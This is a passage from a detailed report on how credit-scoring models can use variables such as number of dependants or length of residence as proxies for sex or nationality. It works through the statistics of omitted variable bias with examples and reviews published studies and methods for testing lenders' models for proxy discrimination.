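The link with age is strongest among the youngest adults, hardly any of whom have children. It weakens as children grow up, though how soon depends on the definition of a dependant. The ONS no longer counts a 20-year-old student who lives at home as a dependent child, but in Germany the student may still have a right to maintenance. A 50-year-old parent can therefore have one dependant or none, depending on the form.

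Some counts of dependants also reveal pregnancy. The Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs (TDHCA, 2026) includes unborn children among a household's dependants for its housing programmes. These rules do not cover credit, but a lender who counted the same way would learn that someone in the household was pregnant. Asking for children's ages, as the Fannie Mae form does, can reveal a recent birth and therefore likely parental leave. A later section covers what lenders in the United States may ask about children.

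### Ethnic origin, migration and religion

In Britain, a lender can infer very little about ethnic origin from whether someone is raising children alone. *Single parents facts and figures*, by the single parents' charity Gingerbread, reports that 80% of single parents are white, the same share as among parents in couples. In the official statistics on separated families, 82% of parents with care and 84% of non-resident parents are white. These figures record ethnic group, so they do not show how family type varies with nationality or country of birth.

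Family size is a more likely link to origin. Among UK families with dependent children, 45.0% have one, 41.0% have two and 14.1% have three or more. If a minority makes up 100 of every 1,000 such families, and 28 of those 100 have three or more children, then 113 of the other 900 must also have three or more to match the national figure. Four in five of the large families would belong to the majority, so a lender could not reliably use family size to identify members of the minority. But if it deducted points for having three or more children, it would do so for 28% of minority families and just under 13% of the others.

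The number of children can also affect a credit decision indirectly. In the credit-scoring model of *Simulating counterfactuals* (2023), which uses artificial applicants, ethnicity, age, marital status and education influence how many children a person has. More children reduce savings and are associated with larger loans, which raise the risk of default. Default rates can therefore differ between ethnic groups partly because of family size, without ethnicity affecting repayment directly. The researchers chose these links for their simulation, so the model illustrates how the connection could work but does not measure it.

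For migrants, too, the effect depends on how the lender defines a dependant. An applicant who lives alone and sends money every month to two children and two parents abroad has no dependants if the lender counts only people at home, and four if it counts everyone the applicant supports. Counting only people at home would make the applicant look better off than they are, while counting everyone could make the variable a proxy for having come from abroad.

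The number of dependants indicates religion mainly when it is high. Amish and strictly Orthodox Jewish families, for instance, have far more children than average, so having eight children can be a fairly strong clue to religion in a town where such a community lives. The invented scorecard would lose most of that information because it treats three children and eight alike, while a model that uses the exact number would keep it.

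### Children and repayment at the Spanish lender

Kim and colleagues also recorded who repaid. The unnamed lender offered online loans of up to €700 and used data from applicants' bank accounts, a practice known as open banking. The shares of loans that went bad were as follows.

| Marital status | No children | One or two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 35% | 41% | 42% |
| Married | 38% | 32% | 35% |
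| Divorced | 38% | 35% | 38% |
| All borrowers | 35% | 36% | 37% |

Across all borrowers, having children made almost no difference to the default rate. Single borrowers with children defaulted more often than those without, while married borrowers with one or two children defaulted less often than those without. A scorecard with a single set of points for children would give them almost no weight and so misestimate the risk for both groups. If the lender had had more single customers, the scorecard would have deducted points for children, and with more married customers it might have added them.

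This is also a reason to doubt that living costs explain the whole pattern, since children cost married parents money too. A second income may offset that cost, or people with steadier finances may be more likely to marry and have children, but the default rates are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Kim and colleagues then trained a model to predict repayment and compared its decisions across groups. They reduced 3,123 variables to 376, used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and tested the model on 38,837 loans. The model did not use sex, age, marital status, single parenthood or number of children as inputs, but the lender's original variables included income per person and loan amount per person, which may reflect household size.

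Differences in approval rates were small when each trait was taken separately. The model approved single parents 3.3 percentage points less often than other borrowers, and people with three or more children 3.0 points less often than people with none. The gap for people with one or two children was 0.2 points. The model approved divorced people 8.2 points less often than married people, which was the largest gap. The researchers treated gaps of up to 10 points as fair.

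Combinations of two traits showed larger gaps. Each gap is the average of two differences in approval rates, one among people who repaid and one among people who defaulted, so that it does not simply reflect different repayment. By this measure, approval rates were 12.3 percentage points lower for single people with three or more children than for single people without children. They were 7.6 points higher for married people with one or two children than for married people without. Among borrowers under 25, those with one or two children had rates 14.0 points lower than those without. Women with three or more children had rates 6.2 points lower than women without, while the gap for men was 0.1 points.

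Some of these groups are very small. Only 36 borrowers in the dataset were under 25 and had three or more children, so the 14.4-point gap for them is unreliable. The figures for single parents are also hard to reconcile. On the same measure, their disadvantage was 6.3 points among women and 7.4 among men, but only 2.6 for both sexes together. Since the model treated women and men almost alike, the combined gap should be close to the gaps for each sex.

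"Single parent" here seems to mean a borrower recorded as single who has children, because the two counts match exactly. That would leave out the 11,629 divorced borrowers with children, and it may include people who live with the other parent. The bad-loan rate of 41% for single parents, compared with 35% for everyone else, is therefore not the rate for everyone who raises children alone.

Because the model did not use the number of children, the study cannot show how many points a lender would give for it. There is little evidence from other lenders. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) examined a decision tree built on an older version of the German data and found six variables that led it to treat women and men unequally. The number of dependants was not one of them. This result is doubtful because that version mislabels the borrowers' sex. According to the UCI Machine Learning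 Repository, single men share a code with women who are or have been married.

Stancu (2025), in *Hidden Bias?*, predicted default on Romanian mortgages using twelve variables, including age, sex, payment delays and debt payments relative to income, but not the number of dependants. Analysts can therefore build a default model without that variable, though the study does not show how much accuracy it would have added.

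## What a model does with a proxy when the protected characteristic is left out

A lender can try to keep nationality or sex out of its credit scores by leaving it out of the model's inputs, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) notes that this generally does not prevent discrimination. If foreign nationals default more often for reasons the lender has not measured, part of that difference shifts the weights of characteristics that are more common among them, which statisticians call omitted variable bias.

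### The formula for one proxy

Suppose that the risk of default follows this rule:

risk = a + b·x + g·M

Here x is 1 for an applicant with a short length of residence and 0 for anyone else, and M is 1 for a foreign national and 0 for a citizen. The base risk, a, is that of a citizen with long residence. The weight b is what short residence adds to the risk among people of the same nationality, so it measures how far residence itself predicts risk. The weight g is the difference in risk between foreign nationals and citizens with the same length of residence.

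Now the lender leaves out M. Let p₁ be the share of foreign nationals among applicants with short residence, and p₀ their share among applicants with long residence. The average risks are:

short residence: a + b + g·p₁

long residence: a + g·p₀

A model that has only x to work with will fit these two averages, so its weight on x is the difference between them:

weight on x = b + g·(p₁ − p₀) = b + g·d

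Here, d is p₁ − p₀, the difference in the share of foreign nationals between the two groups, and g·d is the omitted variable bias.

A note titled *omitted variable bias* (2015) derives the same result for wages, with education as x and race as the omitted trait. It also covers numeric variables, such as years of residence, where d is the covariance of x and M divided by the variance of x. The bias is zero only if g or d is zero. Collecting more data does not remove the bias, since a larger sample only measures the same two averages more precisely. In the first section's example of an accidental proxy, length of residence made no difference within either group, so b was zero and its entire weight was bias.

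The formula is exact for a model that predicts average risk in percentage points. It is only approximate for most scorecards, because they use logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds.

### An example with 1,000 applicants

A lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are foreign nationals and 800 are citizens. Of the foreign nationals, 120 have a short length of residence, as do 30 citizens who have returned from abroad. The base risk of default is 4%. Short residence adds 1 percentage point and foreign nationality adds 3. Those 3 points reflect causes that the lender has not measured, such as insecure jobs, rather than an effect of nationality itself.

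Of the 150 applicants with short residence, 120 are foreign nationals, so p₁ is 0.80. Of the 850 with long residence, 80 are foreign nationals, so p₀ is 0.094. That makes d about 0.706, and the weight on short residence becomes

1 + 3 × 0.706 = 3.1 percentage points

Short residence therefore counts about three times as much as it should. The model predicts a risk of 7.4% for everyone with short residence and 4.3% for everyone else. With a cut-off at 6%, the lender approves 80 of the 200 foreign nationals (40%) and 770 of the 800 citizens (96%).

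| Group | Applicants | Actual risk | Model without nationality | Model with nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, long residence | 770 | 4% | 4.3%, approved | 4%, approved |
| Citizens, short residence | 30 | 5% | 7.4%, refused | 5%, approved |
| Foreign nationals, long residence | 80 | 7% | 4.3%, approved | 7%, refused |
| Foreign nationals, short residence | 120 | 8% | 7.4%, refused | 8%, refused |

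The model without nationality refuses the returning citizens, whose actual risk is below the cut-off, and approves the long-settled foreign nationals, whose actual risk is above it. A routine comparison of predicted and actual default rates would not reveal either error, because the predictions are right on average for each length of residence.

A model that included nationality would predict all four averages correctly, and the lender would then refuse every foreign national. This complicates the claim in *omitted variable bias* that removing the protected variable is likely to amplify discrimination. Removal triples the weight on residence here, but it also raises the approval rate of foreign nationals from zero to 40% and harms the returning citizens instead.

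Including nationality would not make the score accurate for individuals either. Suppose that half of the foreign nationals in each residence group have insecure jobs, that no citizens do, and that an insecure job adds 6 percentage points to the risk. The average difference between foreign nationals and citizens is still 3 points. A long-settled foreign national with a secure job has a risk of 4%, the same as a long-settled citizen. But the model that includes nationality uses it as a proxy for job security and estimates this person's risk at 7%, so the lender refuses credit.

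The formula also gives the share of the nationality effect that remains in the predictions when the lender leaves nationality out. Without nationality, the model predicts an average risk of 6.2% for foreign nationals and 4.4% for citizens, a gap of 1.8 percentage points, compared with an actual gap of 3.6 points. Short residence is 56 percentage points more common among foreign nationals, so its own effect of 1 point explains about 0.6 points of the predicted gap. The other 1.2 points come from the nationality effect, so the model captures 40% of that 3-point effect through length of residence.

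That 40% is the square of the correlation between x and M, or R², which is the share of the variation in nationality that residence explains. None of the effect would return if residence were uncorrelated with nationality, and all of it would return if residence identified every foreign national. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a way to remove such proxy effects without deleting the variable, which the section on remedies explains.

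### Combinations of weak proxies

Real models have many inputs, and the same reasoning applies to all of them together. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) gives the general formula for a price that ignores a protected trait. For credit and nationality, it becomes:

predicted risk = P(foreign national) × risk of foreign nationals + P(citizen) × risk of citizens

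Both probabilities and both risks are for people who gave the same answers as the applicant. For short residence in the example, this gives 0.80 × 8% + 0.20 × 5% = 7.4%. Fitting the model to past defaults is enough to produce this number, without calculating anyone's probability of being a foreign national.

If applicants who give the same answers carry the same risk whatever their nationality, leaving nationality out does not change the model's predictions. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states the equivalent condition for insurance. If their risk does differ by nationality, the model picks up more of that difference the better the answers predict nationality. Several answers that each predict nationality poorly can predict it well in combination.

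Suppose that three facts about an applicant, such as a recent first account, a prepaid phone and a furnished flat, each apply to 60% of the 200 foreign nationals and 20% of the 800 citizens, and that they occur independently within each group. The chance that an applicant is a foreign national is 20% before any of these facts is known. It rises to 43% when one is known to apply, 69% when two are and 87% when all three are.

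| Facts known to apply | Chance of being a foreign national |
|---|---|
| None known | 20% |
| One | 43% |
| Two | 69% |
| Three | 87% |

Each of the three facts triples the odds that an applicant is not a citizen. A reviewer who checked the variables separately would find that most people with a prepaid phone are citizens, and might approve all three. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* makes the same point, and adds that people cannot always anticipate which patterns will let a model approximate a sensitive trait.

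An ordinary scorecard can combine proxies because adding points for separate answers works much like multiplying odds. More flexible methods can also use combinations that a scorecard doesn't capture, such as age and length of residence, which together show who came from abroad. A scorecard gives a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old the same points for 20 years of residence. A decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of questions, can split them by age first and then treat 20 years of residence differently for each age group.

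A flexible model can also single out one revealing value. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* gives the example of a yes-or-no variable that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. Its correlation with the group may be low, but a "yes" identifies a member with certainty. The expiry date of a residence permit works this way.

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2020), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues use the term "triangulation" for the recovery of an omitted trait. In their illustration, two groups have the same average value of some characteristic, but one group has more people at both extremes and a higher default rate. A straight line cannot capture this difference, but a curve can rise at both ends and so predict more defaults for the group with more people at the extremes.

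They then looked for triangulation in 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They tested how well logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, could each predict from the loan data whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic. Their main measure was the AUC, which here is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen Black or Hispanic borrower a higher predicted chance of being Black or Hispanic than a randomly chosen other borrower. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

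Logistic regression predicted race with an AUC of 0.748 and the random forest with an AUC of 0.753. Their R² values were 6.1% and 8.1%. By the rule from the thousand-applicant example, if race had its own effect on default in these data, only about 6% to 8% of that effect would show up in the average predictions for the two groups. Fuster and colleagues call the forest "strikingly better" at predicting race, which fits the difference in R² better than the difference in AUC.

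The random forest also predicted default better, but little of the improvement came from recovering race. Adding race and its interactions with the other variables to the logistic regression accounted for about 8% of the total improvement in AUC, and switching to the random forest accounted for the other 92%. Most of the gain therefore came from modelling more accurately how income, credit scores and loan terms relate to default.

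### Predicting sex from financial records

Mortgage files contain relatively few variables. *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged* (Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos, 2023) uses far more detailed data, from 180 million bank transactions by about 100,000 applicants to a British lender that mainly serves public-sector workers. Logistic regression predicted the applicants' sex with an AUC of 0.832, and XGBoost, the tree-based method used in the Spanish study, reached 0.917. The AUCs for predicting whether an applicant had a child were 0.824 and 0.917, respectively.

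These numbers overstate how much ordinary spending reveals. The most important input for predicting sex was whether the applicant had a child, which was inferred from child benefit payments. Its importance was 0.611, compared with 0.013 for the next input, spending on fashion and beauty. In Britain only one parent can receive child benefit for a given child, and in most couples it is the mother, so the payment itself is a strong sign that the account belongs to a woman. Sex was, in turn, the most important input for predicting whether the applicant had a child. A lender that left out both traits and the benefit payments would probably get a lower AUC.

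The study also sorted applicants into five groups by their financial behaviour, without using sex as an input. One group was almost entirely women, compared with 74% of all applicants, though the inputs again included child benefit.

The 2026 audit of Taiwanese credit card data, *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, found a much weaker link. It used 30,000 records and twelve set-ups, combining two types of model, three ways of correcting for the small number of defaults and two sets of inputs. The best attempt to predict sex reached an AUC of 0.65. Age was the strongest signal, followed by marital status. Among the financial variables, the credit limit and the latest bill carried the most information about sex.

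An AUC of 0.65 means that the model ranks a woman and a man the wrong way round in about one pair in three, although the audit describes this as reconstructing sex with "high fidelity". If the predictions follow bell curves of equal width for both sexes, 0.65 corresponds to an R² of about 7%. The audit is a short preprint without margins of error, and 0.65 is the highest of its twelve results.

The audit also infers too much from differences between women and men in SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the separate variables. The contribution of age differed most between the sexes, but the average contributions will differ whenever women and men in the data have different ages, even if sex has no connection with default. To show that a model of default uses age as a proxy for sex, the audit would have needed to show that sex predicts default among people of the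 same age (g in the formula). Its results show that the data contain some information about sex, but not how much of that information reaches the credit score.

### Car loans with and without the borrower's sex

Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, measured how leaving out sex changes a model's weights and decisions. They obtained records of 79,386 car loans that a large bank in an EU country made between 2003 and 2009. Women held 26.7% of the loans. The bank counted a loan as bad after two missed monthly payments in a row, which happened with 1.3% of women's loans and 1.8% of men's.

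The researchers fitted a logistic regression with twelve variables, including sex, on 80% of the loans and tested it on the rest. Women had 37% lower odds of a bad loan than men with otherwise identical answers, so g in the formula was negative for women. Leaving sex out should therefore lower the weights of answers that are more common among women, and it did. Positive weights in the table mean a higher risk.

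| Answer | Weight with sex in the model | Weight without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Job typical of women | −0.51 | −0.61 |
| Low income | −0.43 | −0.47 |
| Divorced | 1.96 | 1.84 |
| Widowed | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| One child | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Job typical of men | −0.27 | −0.22 |

Female borrowers were more often divorced or widowed and tended to have lower incomes. The weight for jobs typical of men moved in the opposite direction, again as the formula predicts. No single variable replaced sex. The largest shift in the table is 0.15, for widowed applicants, while sex itself had a weight of −0.46 before it was left out.

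Leaving out sex hardly changed the model's accuracy. The AUC on the test loans, here the chance that a bad loan receives a higher estimated risk than a good one, was 0.8901 with sex as an input and 0.8898 without it. The AUC fell to 0.881 when the researchers also deleted marital status, income and occupation, the variables most directly linked to sex.

The decisions changed a good deal more. Andreeva and Matuszyk simulated them for unmarried applicants, because in married couples the husband often applies for both. If the lender refused 60% of these applicants, the refusal rates would be:

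| Unmarried applicants | Model with sex | Model without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 45% | 54% |
| Men | 71% | 65% |

Two models can rank good and bad loans equally well overall while making mistakes about different people, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model. The choice could decide whether an unmarried woman got the loan. Leaving out sex reduced the gap between women and men from 26 percentage points to 11, which disadvantaged women, who were the safer borrowers. In the thousand-applicant example, leaving out nationality also favoured the group with the higher average risk.

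The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The bank had already approved every loan in the data, so the simulation does not show how these models would treat the full range of applicants. A refusal rate of 60% is also very high for a portfolio in which fewer than 2% of loans went bad.

Andreeva and Matuszyk also fitted separate models for women and men, and the effect of having children differed between them, which the formula does not allow for. Among women, having three or more children roughly tripled the odds of a bad loan compared with having none. Among men, it raised the odds by about 17%, too little to distinguish from chance. The joint model without sex put the increase at 42% for everyone, closer to the men's figure because almost three-quarters of the borrowers were men. It would therefore overestimate the effect for men and underestimate it for women. The estimate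 for women is imprecise, since only 3% of all borrowers had three or more children and the data for the women's model included only 220 bad loans.

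## How to test a model for proxy effects

To test whether a credit score uses length of residence as a proxy for nationality, a lender needs a model it can run, a sample of past applications with decisions and later repayments, and each applicant's nationality. Testing the number of dependants as a proxy for sex works the same way, but requires each applicant's sex instead of nationality.

| Step | Input | Output | What can go wrong |
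|---|---|---|---|
| Compare outcomes | decisions, scores, repayments, nationality | approval rates, score gaps and error rates for each group | a badly chosen comparison can hide a gap, and a gap does not identify its cause |
| Measure association | the model's variables, nationality | how well the variables predict nationality, alone and together | a variable can predict nationality without affecting the score |
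| Measure influence | the model, altered applications | changes in scores and decisions | altered applications can describe people who could not exist |

A variable counts as a proxy only if it shows both association and influence.

### Comparing outcomes

In the thousand-applicant example from the previous section, the lender approves 80 of 200 foreign nationals and 770 of 800 citizens. The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's:

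adverse impact ratio = 0.40 / 0.9625 ≈ 0.42

US employment guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and many people apply this "four-fifths rule" elsewhere as a rule of thumb. The ratio depends on the cut-off. If the lender accepted risks of up to 8%, the same model would approve everybody and the ratio would be 1, although foreign nationals would still have worse scores. When a lender approves almost everyone, the ratio can also be close to 1 even if refusal rates differ widely. For example, approval rates of 96% and 99% give a ratio of 0.97, although the lender refuses one group four times as often as the other.

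A gap in approval rates may also reflect a real difference in risk. Skanderson and Ritter (2014), in *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards*, therefore stress that a lender should compare qualified applicants. One way is to look only at applicants who would repay. The example's default rates give the following results.

| Measure | Foreign nationals | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 40% | 96% |
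| Average predicted risk | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| Refusal rate among people who would repay | 60% | 4% |
| Approval rate among people who would default | 37% | 95% |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 7% | 4% |

By most of these measures, the model appears too harsh on foreign nationals, but by the last it appears too lenient. The lender refuses many recently arrived foreign nationals who would repay, while approving long-settled ones whose risk it underestimates. It should choose its measures before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to report whichever looks best. A real lender cannot fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

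Another common check compares applicants who are alike in other respects, such as income and time in the job. This check can miss a proxy effect if the lender also holds the suspected proxy constant. In the example, the lender refuses everyone with short residence and approves everyone with long residence, whatever their nationality, so comparing people with the same length of residence would show no gap between nationalities.

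### Measuring association

The AUC from the previous section can also be calculated for a single variable, with ties counting half. Short residence applies to 60% of foreign nationals and 3.75% of citizens. If the lender pairs a random foreign national with a random citizen, only the foreign national has short residence in 57.8% of pairs, and both or neither do in 40.8%. The AUC is therefore 0.578 + 0.408/2, or about 0.78.

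The lender should then fit a model that predicts nationality from all the variables together, and test it on applicants left out of the fitting. It should then repeat this without length of residence. If the AUC hardly falls, the other variables carry the same information about nationality.

These tests are easy to misread in small datasets. Hassani (2020), in *Societal biases reinforcement through machine learning*, tried to predict sex from income, dependants and other answers in 597 loan applications. The model's F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most members of a group and seldom mislabels others, was 0.33 on the original data and 0.86 after Hassani added synthetic records to even out the groups. Women made up 19% of the applicants, so labelling everybody a woman would score about 0.32. The original data therefore barely helped the model identify women, and the 0.86 obtained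 with synthetic records is weak evidence about real applicants.

An average measure such as the AUC can also miss a rare value that identifies a group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, whose author works for the US lending company Upstart, instead looks for the most revealing value or range of values. The test divides a variable into ranges, calculates the share of group members in each, and flags the variable if the highest share reaches a threshold. With π as the group's share of all applicants, the threshold is

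T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

B is the strength of evidence the lender requires, measured by how many times more common a value must be among group members than among others. Adjusting the threshold for group size matters when the group is small. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the applicants, but 28% for one that makes up 2%. A fixed threshold of 95% would almost never flag a variable that reveals membership of the smaller group.

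In the example, short residence is 16 times as common among foreign nationals as among citizens, so it would narrowly pass with B = 19 and fail with B = 10. The paper lets the lender choose B, and the lender has an obvious interest in a high value. The lender also chooses how narrow the ranges are. Very narrow ranges contain few people, so some will have a high share of foreign nationals by chance.

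*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes testing the finished score as well, by checking whether it predicts its intended outcome better than outcomes it should not predict. The score in the example predicts nationality with an AUC of 0.78 but default with an AUC of only 0.54. This gap is weaker evidence against the score than it looks, because even a model that knew the actual risk of all four groups would reach only 0.57 for default, since most of the variation within each group is due to chance.

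The comparison can mislead when one outcome is rare. In law school data, the model predicted grades with an AUC of 0.65 and high family income with an AUC of 0.54. But after recalibration, its errors for 92% of applicants were smaller on family income than on grades, so it failed the test. Only about 8% of applicants had a high family income, so a model can be nearly right about the other 92% by giving everyone a low probability of having one.

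*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) notes that, in insurance, predicting the characteristic accurately shows that proxy discrimination is possible but doesn't show how much of it there is.

### Measuring influence

The simplest way to measure a variable's influence is to give every applicant the same value for it and run the model again. If everyone in the example is given long residence, the lender approves all 150 people it previously refused, 120 of them foreign nationals.

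Another way is to shuffle the answers, so that each applicant receives the length of residence of somebody chosen at random. A decision changes whenever the new answer differs from the old one, which happens to 25.5% of applicants (57% of foreign nationals and 18% of citizens). After shuffling, the approval rate averages 85% in both groups. The whole gap disappears because the model has only one variable. In a larger model, some of the gap would normally remain.

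Shuffling can give a 25-year-old 40 years of residence. The training data contains no such person, so the model's prediction is of little use. The lender can reduce this problem by shuffling length of residence only among people of similar age. It should also shuffle closely related variables together. If account age carries much of the same information as length of residence, shuffling either one alone will understate their joint effect.

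Shapley values, the SHAP values of the previous section, have a similar problem. They assign each variable a share of the difference between an applicant's predicted risk and the average. To calculate these shares, the software must work out what the model would predict without knowing one of the variables. Some software replaces the missing answer with answers from randomly chosen applicants, while other software uses only applicants whose other answers match those of the applicant being scored.

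Suppose a model adds 3.1 percentage points to predicted risk for short residence and ignores account history, and that the applicants with short residence are exactly those with a short account history. A recent arrival's predicted risk is then 2.6 points above average. Filling in random answers attributes all 2.6 points to residence. Using matching applicants attributes 1.3 points to residence and 1.3 to account history, even though changing the account history would not change anyone's score.

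If the model instead adds 1.55 points for each variable, both methods attribute 1.3 points to each. If six such variables shared the weight equally, each would get about 0.4 points. A reviewer who looks only for large contributions could dismiss all six, although together they determine whether the applicant gets the loan. The reviewer can avoid this by adding up the contributions of related variables, provided they know which ones are related.

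### Finding proxies inside a model

A model can approve groups at equal rates and still use proxies. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that uses postal codes to pick out white neighbourhoods, then hides this by also offering loans to people who show little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Race and approval are no longer associated, but the bank still sorts people by race in making its decisions.

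Their method therefore examines the intermediate results of a calculation, such as the answer to one question in a decision tree. It splits the model into an intermediate result u and the remaining calculation that uses u. The model has proxy use if u is associated with the protected characteristic Z by at least ε and influences the decision by at least δ. The person running the test chooses both thresholds. Association is

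1 − [H(u|Z) + H(Z|u)] / H(u,Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(u|Z) is the uncertainty about u once Z is known, and H(u,Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 0 if u and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the chance that a decision changes when u is replaced by a randomly chosen person's value, which is the same shuffling as before. In the thousand-applicant example, short residence has an association of 0.21 and an influence of 0.255.

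Datta and colleagues tested a decision tree trained on a Japanese dataset of 125 credit applicants, with the applicants' sex left out. The tree's decisions had an association of 0.005 with sex, but its first question, whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020. A test of the decisions alone would have missed this stronger association. The researchers add that a lender might have a good reason to ask about joblessness, and leave that judgement to people rather than to the algorithm.

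The method needs full access to the model and data on the protected characteristic. It can miss many weak proxies that are spread across the model and matter only in combination. A lender could also evade it by rearranging the calculation.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, deal with combinations in models that add up weighted variables. They look at every component that includes all, part or none of each term:

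model = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

component = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

Allowing fractions matters, as an invented model shows. Suppose that predicted risk rises by 0.05 percentage points for each year of age and falls by 0.10 points for each year of residence. Taking all of the age term and half of the residence term gives

0.05 × age − 0.05 × length of residence = 0.05 × age at arrival

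This component picks out people who came from abroad, which neither variable does so cleanly on its own.

Association here is the squared correlation between the component and the protected characteristic. Influence is the component's variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions. The algorithm looks for the most influential component whose association reaches the threshold. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting the threshold for either association or influence much above 0.05, since a squared correlation of 0.05 already means a correlation of about 0.22. In the thousand-applicant example, short residence has an association of 0.40 and an influence of 1.

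They also trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 variables, none of which measured race directly. One component combined 58 variables and had an association of at least 0.85 with racial composition, compared with 0.73 for the most strongly associated single variable. Another component had 14.5 times the variance of the model's predictions, because other terms in the model cancelled most of its effect. Deleting some of those terms could therefore make the remaining proxy stronger.

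The lender can declare one variable exempt, such as missed payments, which are an obvious reason to refuse credit. The algorithm then reports only proxies that do not depend on that variable, or that predict the characteristic noticeably better than that variable does alone.

### Chance differences and the variables behind them

Approval rates will differ somewhat between any two groups by chance. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, by Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, uses a chi-squared test to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. It compares the observed number of people in each cell of a table with the number expected if nationality made no difference:

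χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

The lender in the example approves 85% of all applicants. At that rate it would approve 170 foreign nationals, but it approves only 80. The chi-squared statistic, summed over all four cells, is 397. If approval were unrelated to nationality, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The same test can be run separately on people who repaid, people who defaulted, or people in the same risk class.

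A statistically significant difference can be small. With 100,000 applicants in each group, the difference between approval rates of 90.0% and 89.5% would be significant, even though the adverse impact ratio is 0.99. Lenders should report both the ratio and the result of the significance test.

To find which variables are responsible for a difference between groups, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin give every applicant the same value of one variable, rerun the model and repeat the test. They do this for each possible value. If the difference stops being significant for at least one value, they call the variable a candidate. Unlike a correlation, this method takes account of how the model uses the variable.

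They first applied the method to 1,000 German loans. Most models trained without sex passed the test, but one decision tree failed with a p-value of 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time. A tree trained with slightly different settings passed. The method found six candidate variables in the failing tree: loan duration, credit history, loan purpose, savings, account status and whether the borrower had a telephone. Having a telephone was only weakly correlated with sex or default, so checking correlations would probably have missed it.

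But a candidate is not necessarily a proxy. When a model only just fails the test, changing a few decisions may make it pass. For one value of account status, the tree approved everybody, which removes any gap between groups, whatever its cause.

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin also tested their models on 8,575 Taiwanese credit card customers whose records they had not used for training. XGBoost and a neural network failed the test for equal approval rates between women and men. The variables that might explain XGBoost's failure were credit history, bill amounts, the credit limit and previous payments. These results are more reliable than the German ones, because the researchers tested the German models on the loans they had used to train them, and the German data on sex are wrong.

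### The German Credit data

The German Credit data, which cover the bank loans from 1973 to 1975 mentioned in the section on dependants, contain more of the relevant variables than most public datasets. They record sex combined with marital status, whether the borrower was a foreign worker, the number of dependants, and how many years the borrower had lived at the current home. The last variable does not measure length of residence in the country.

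*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of 200 datasets, found 35 uses of the German data in fairness research. This made the data the third most popular choice, according to *Representation Fidelity* (2026), which also uses them.

In 2019, Grömping showed that the documentation contained serious errors and published a corrected version. The most damaging error is the mislabelling of sex mentioned earlier. The old documentation described everyone with a certain code as female, but single men share that code with many of the women, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from the data. The 310 "women" in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* therefore include an unknown number of single men, and an apparent difference between women and men may partly be a difference in marital status.

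The error persists in research and software. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) split the variable into sex and marital status two years after the correction. R Documentation's *german.credit* page for the fairness package fairml describes a ready-made "Gender" column taken from the same variable.

The old documentation also reversed the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. This does not change a model's predictions, which depend only on telling the two codes apart, but it reverses their interpretation. The corrected data include fewer than 50 foreign workers, too few for a reliable test.

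The original documentation lists the number of dependants as numerical, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository now lists it as having only two categories. One category of the job variable combines being unemployed or unskilled with being "non-resident", so deleting the foreign-worker variable may still leave information about migration in the data.

Even with perfect labels, the data would have limited value for testing a modern score. The bank had approved every loan, and whoever compiled the sample included far more bad loans than usual (300 of the 1,000). The data are useful for checking that a method runs, but published findings about the women and men in them deserve little weight.

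### When nationality or sex is not recorded

Many lenders do not know their applicants' nationality or sex, and the law sometimes prevents them from asking. They can run a voluntary survey, link their records to an official register, or estimate the missing characteristic from names and addresses.

A survey gives the most direct answer but covers only those who respond. Suppose the lender in the example surveys applicants after its decisions and gets replies from 60% of those it approved but only 20% of those it refused. Among those who reply, the approval rate is 67% for foreign nationals and 99% for citizens, so the adverse impact ratio appears to be 0.68 instead of 0.42. Asking before the decision removes this cause of error, although recent arrivals may still be less willing to state their nationality.

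Linking records to a register does not depend on people answering a survey, but it loses people whose names or addresses do not match, and recent arrivals may not be in the register yet. The register must also include the groups being compared. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) uses the North Carolina voter register, which includes voters' self-reported race. That register would not help in studying nationality, because only US citizens can register to vote. The study's insurance prices were also available only for postal areas, not for individual voters.

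In the United States, the usual way to estimate race or ethnicity is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines the share of people with a surname who belong to a group with where members of that group live:
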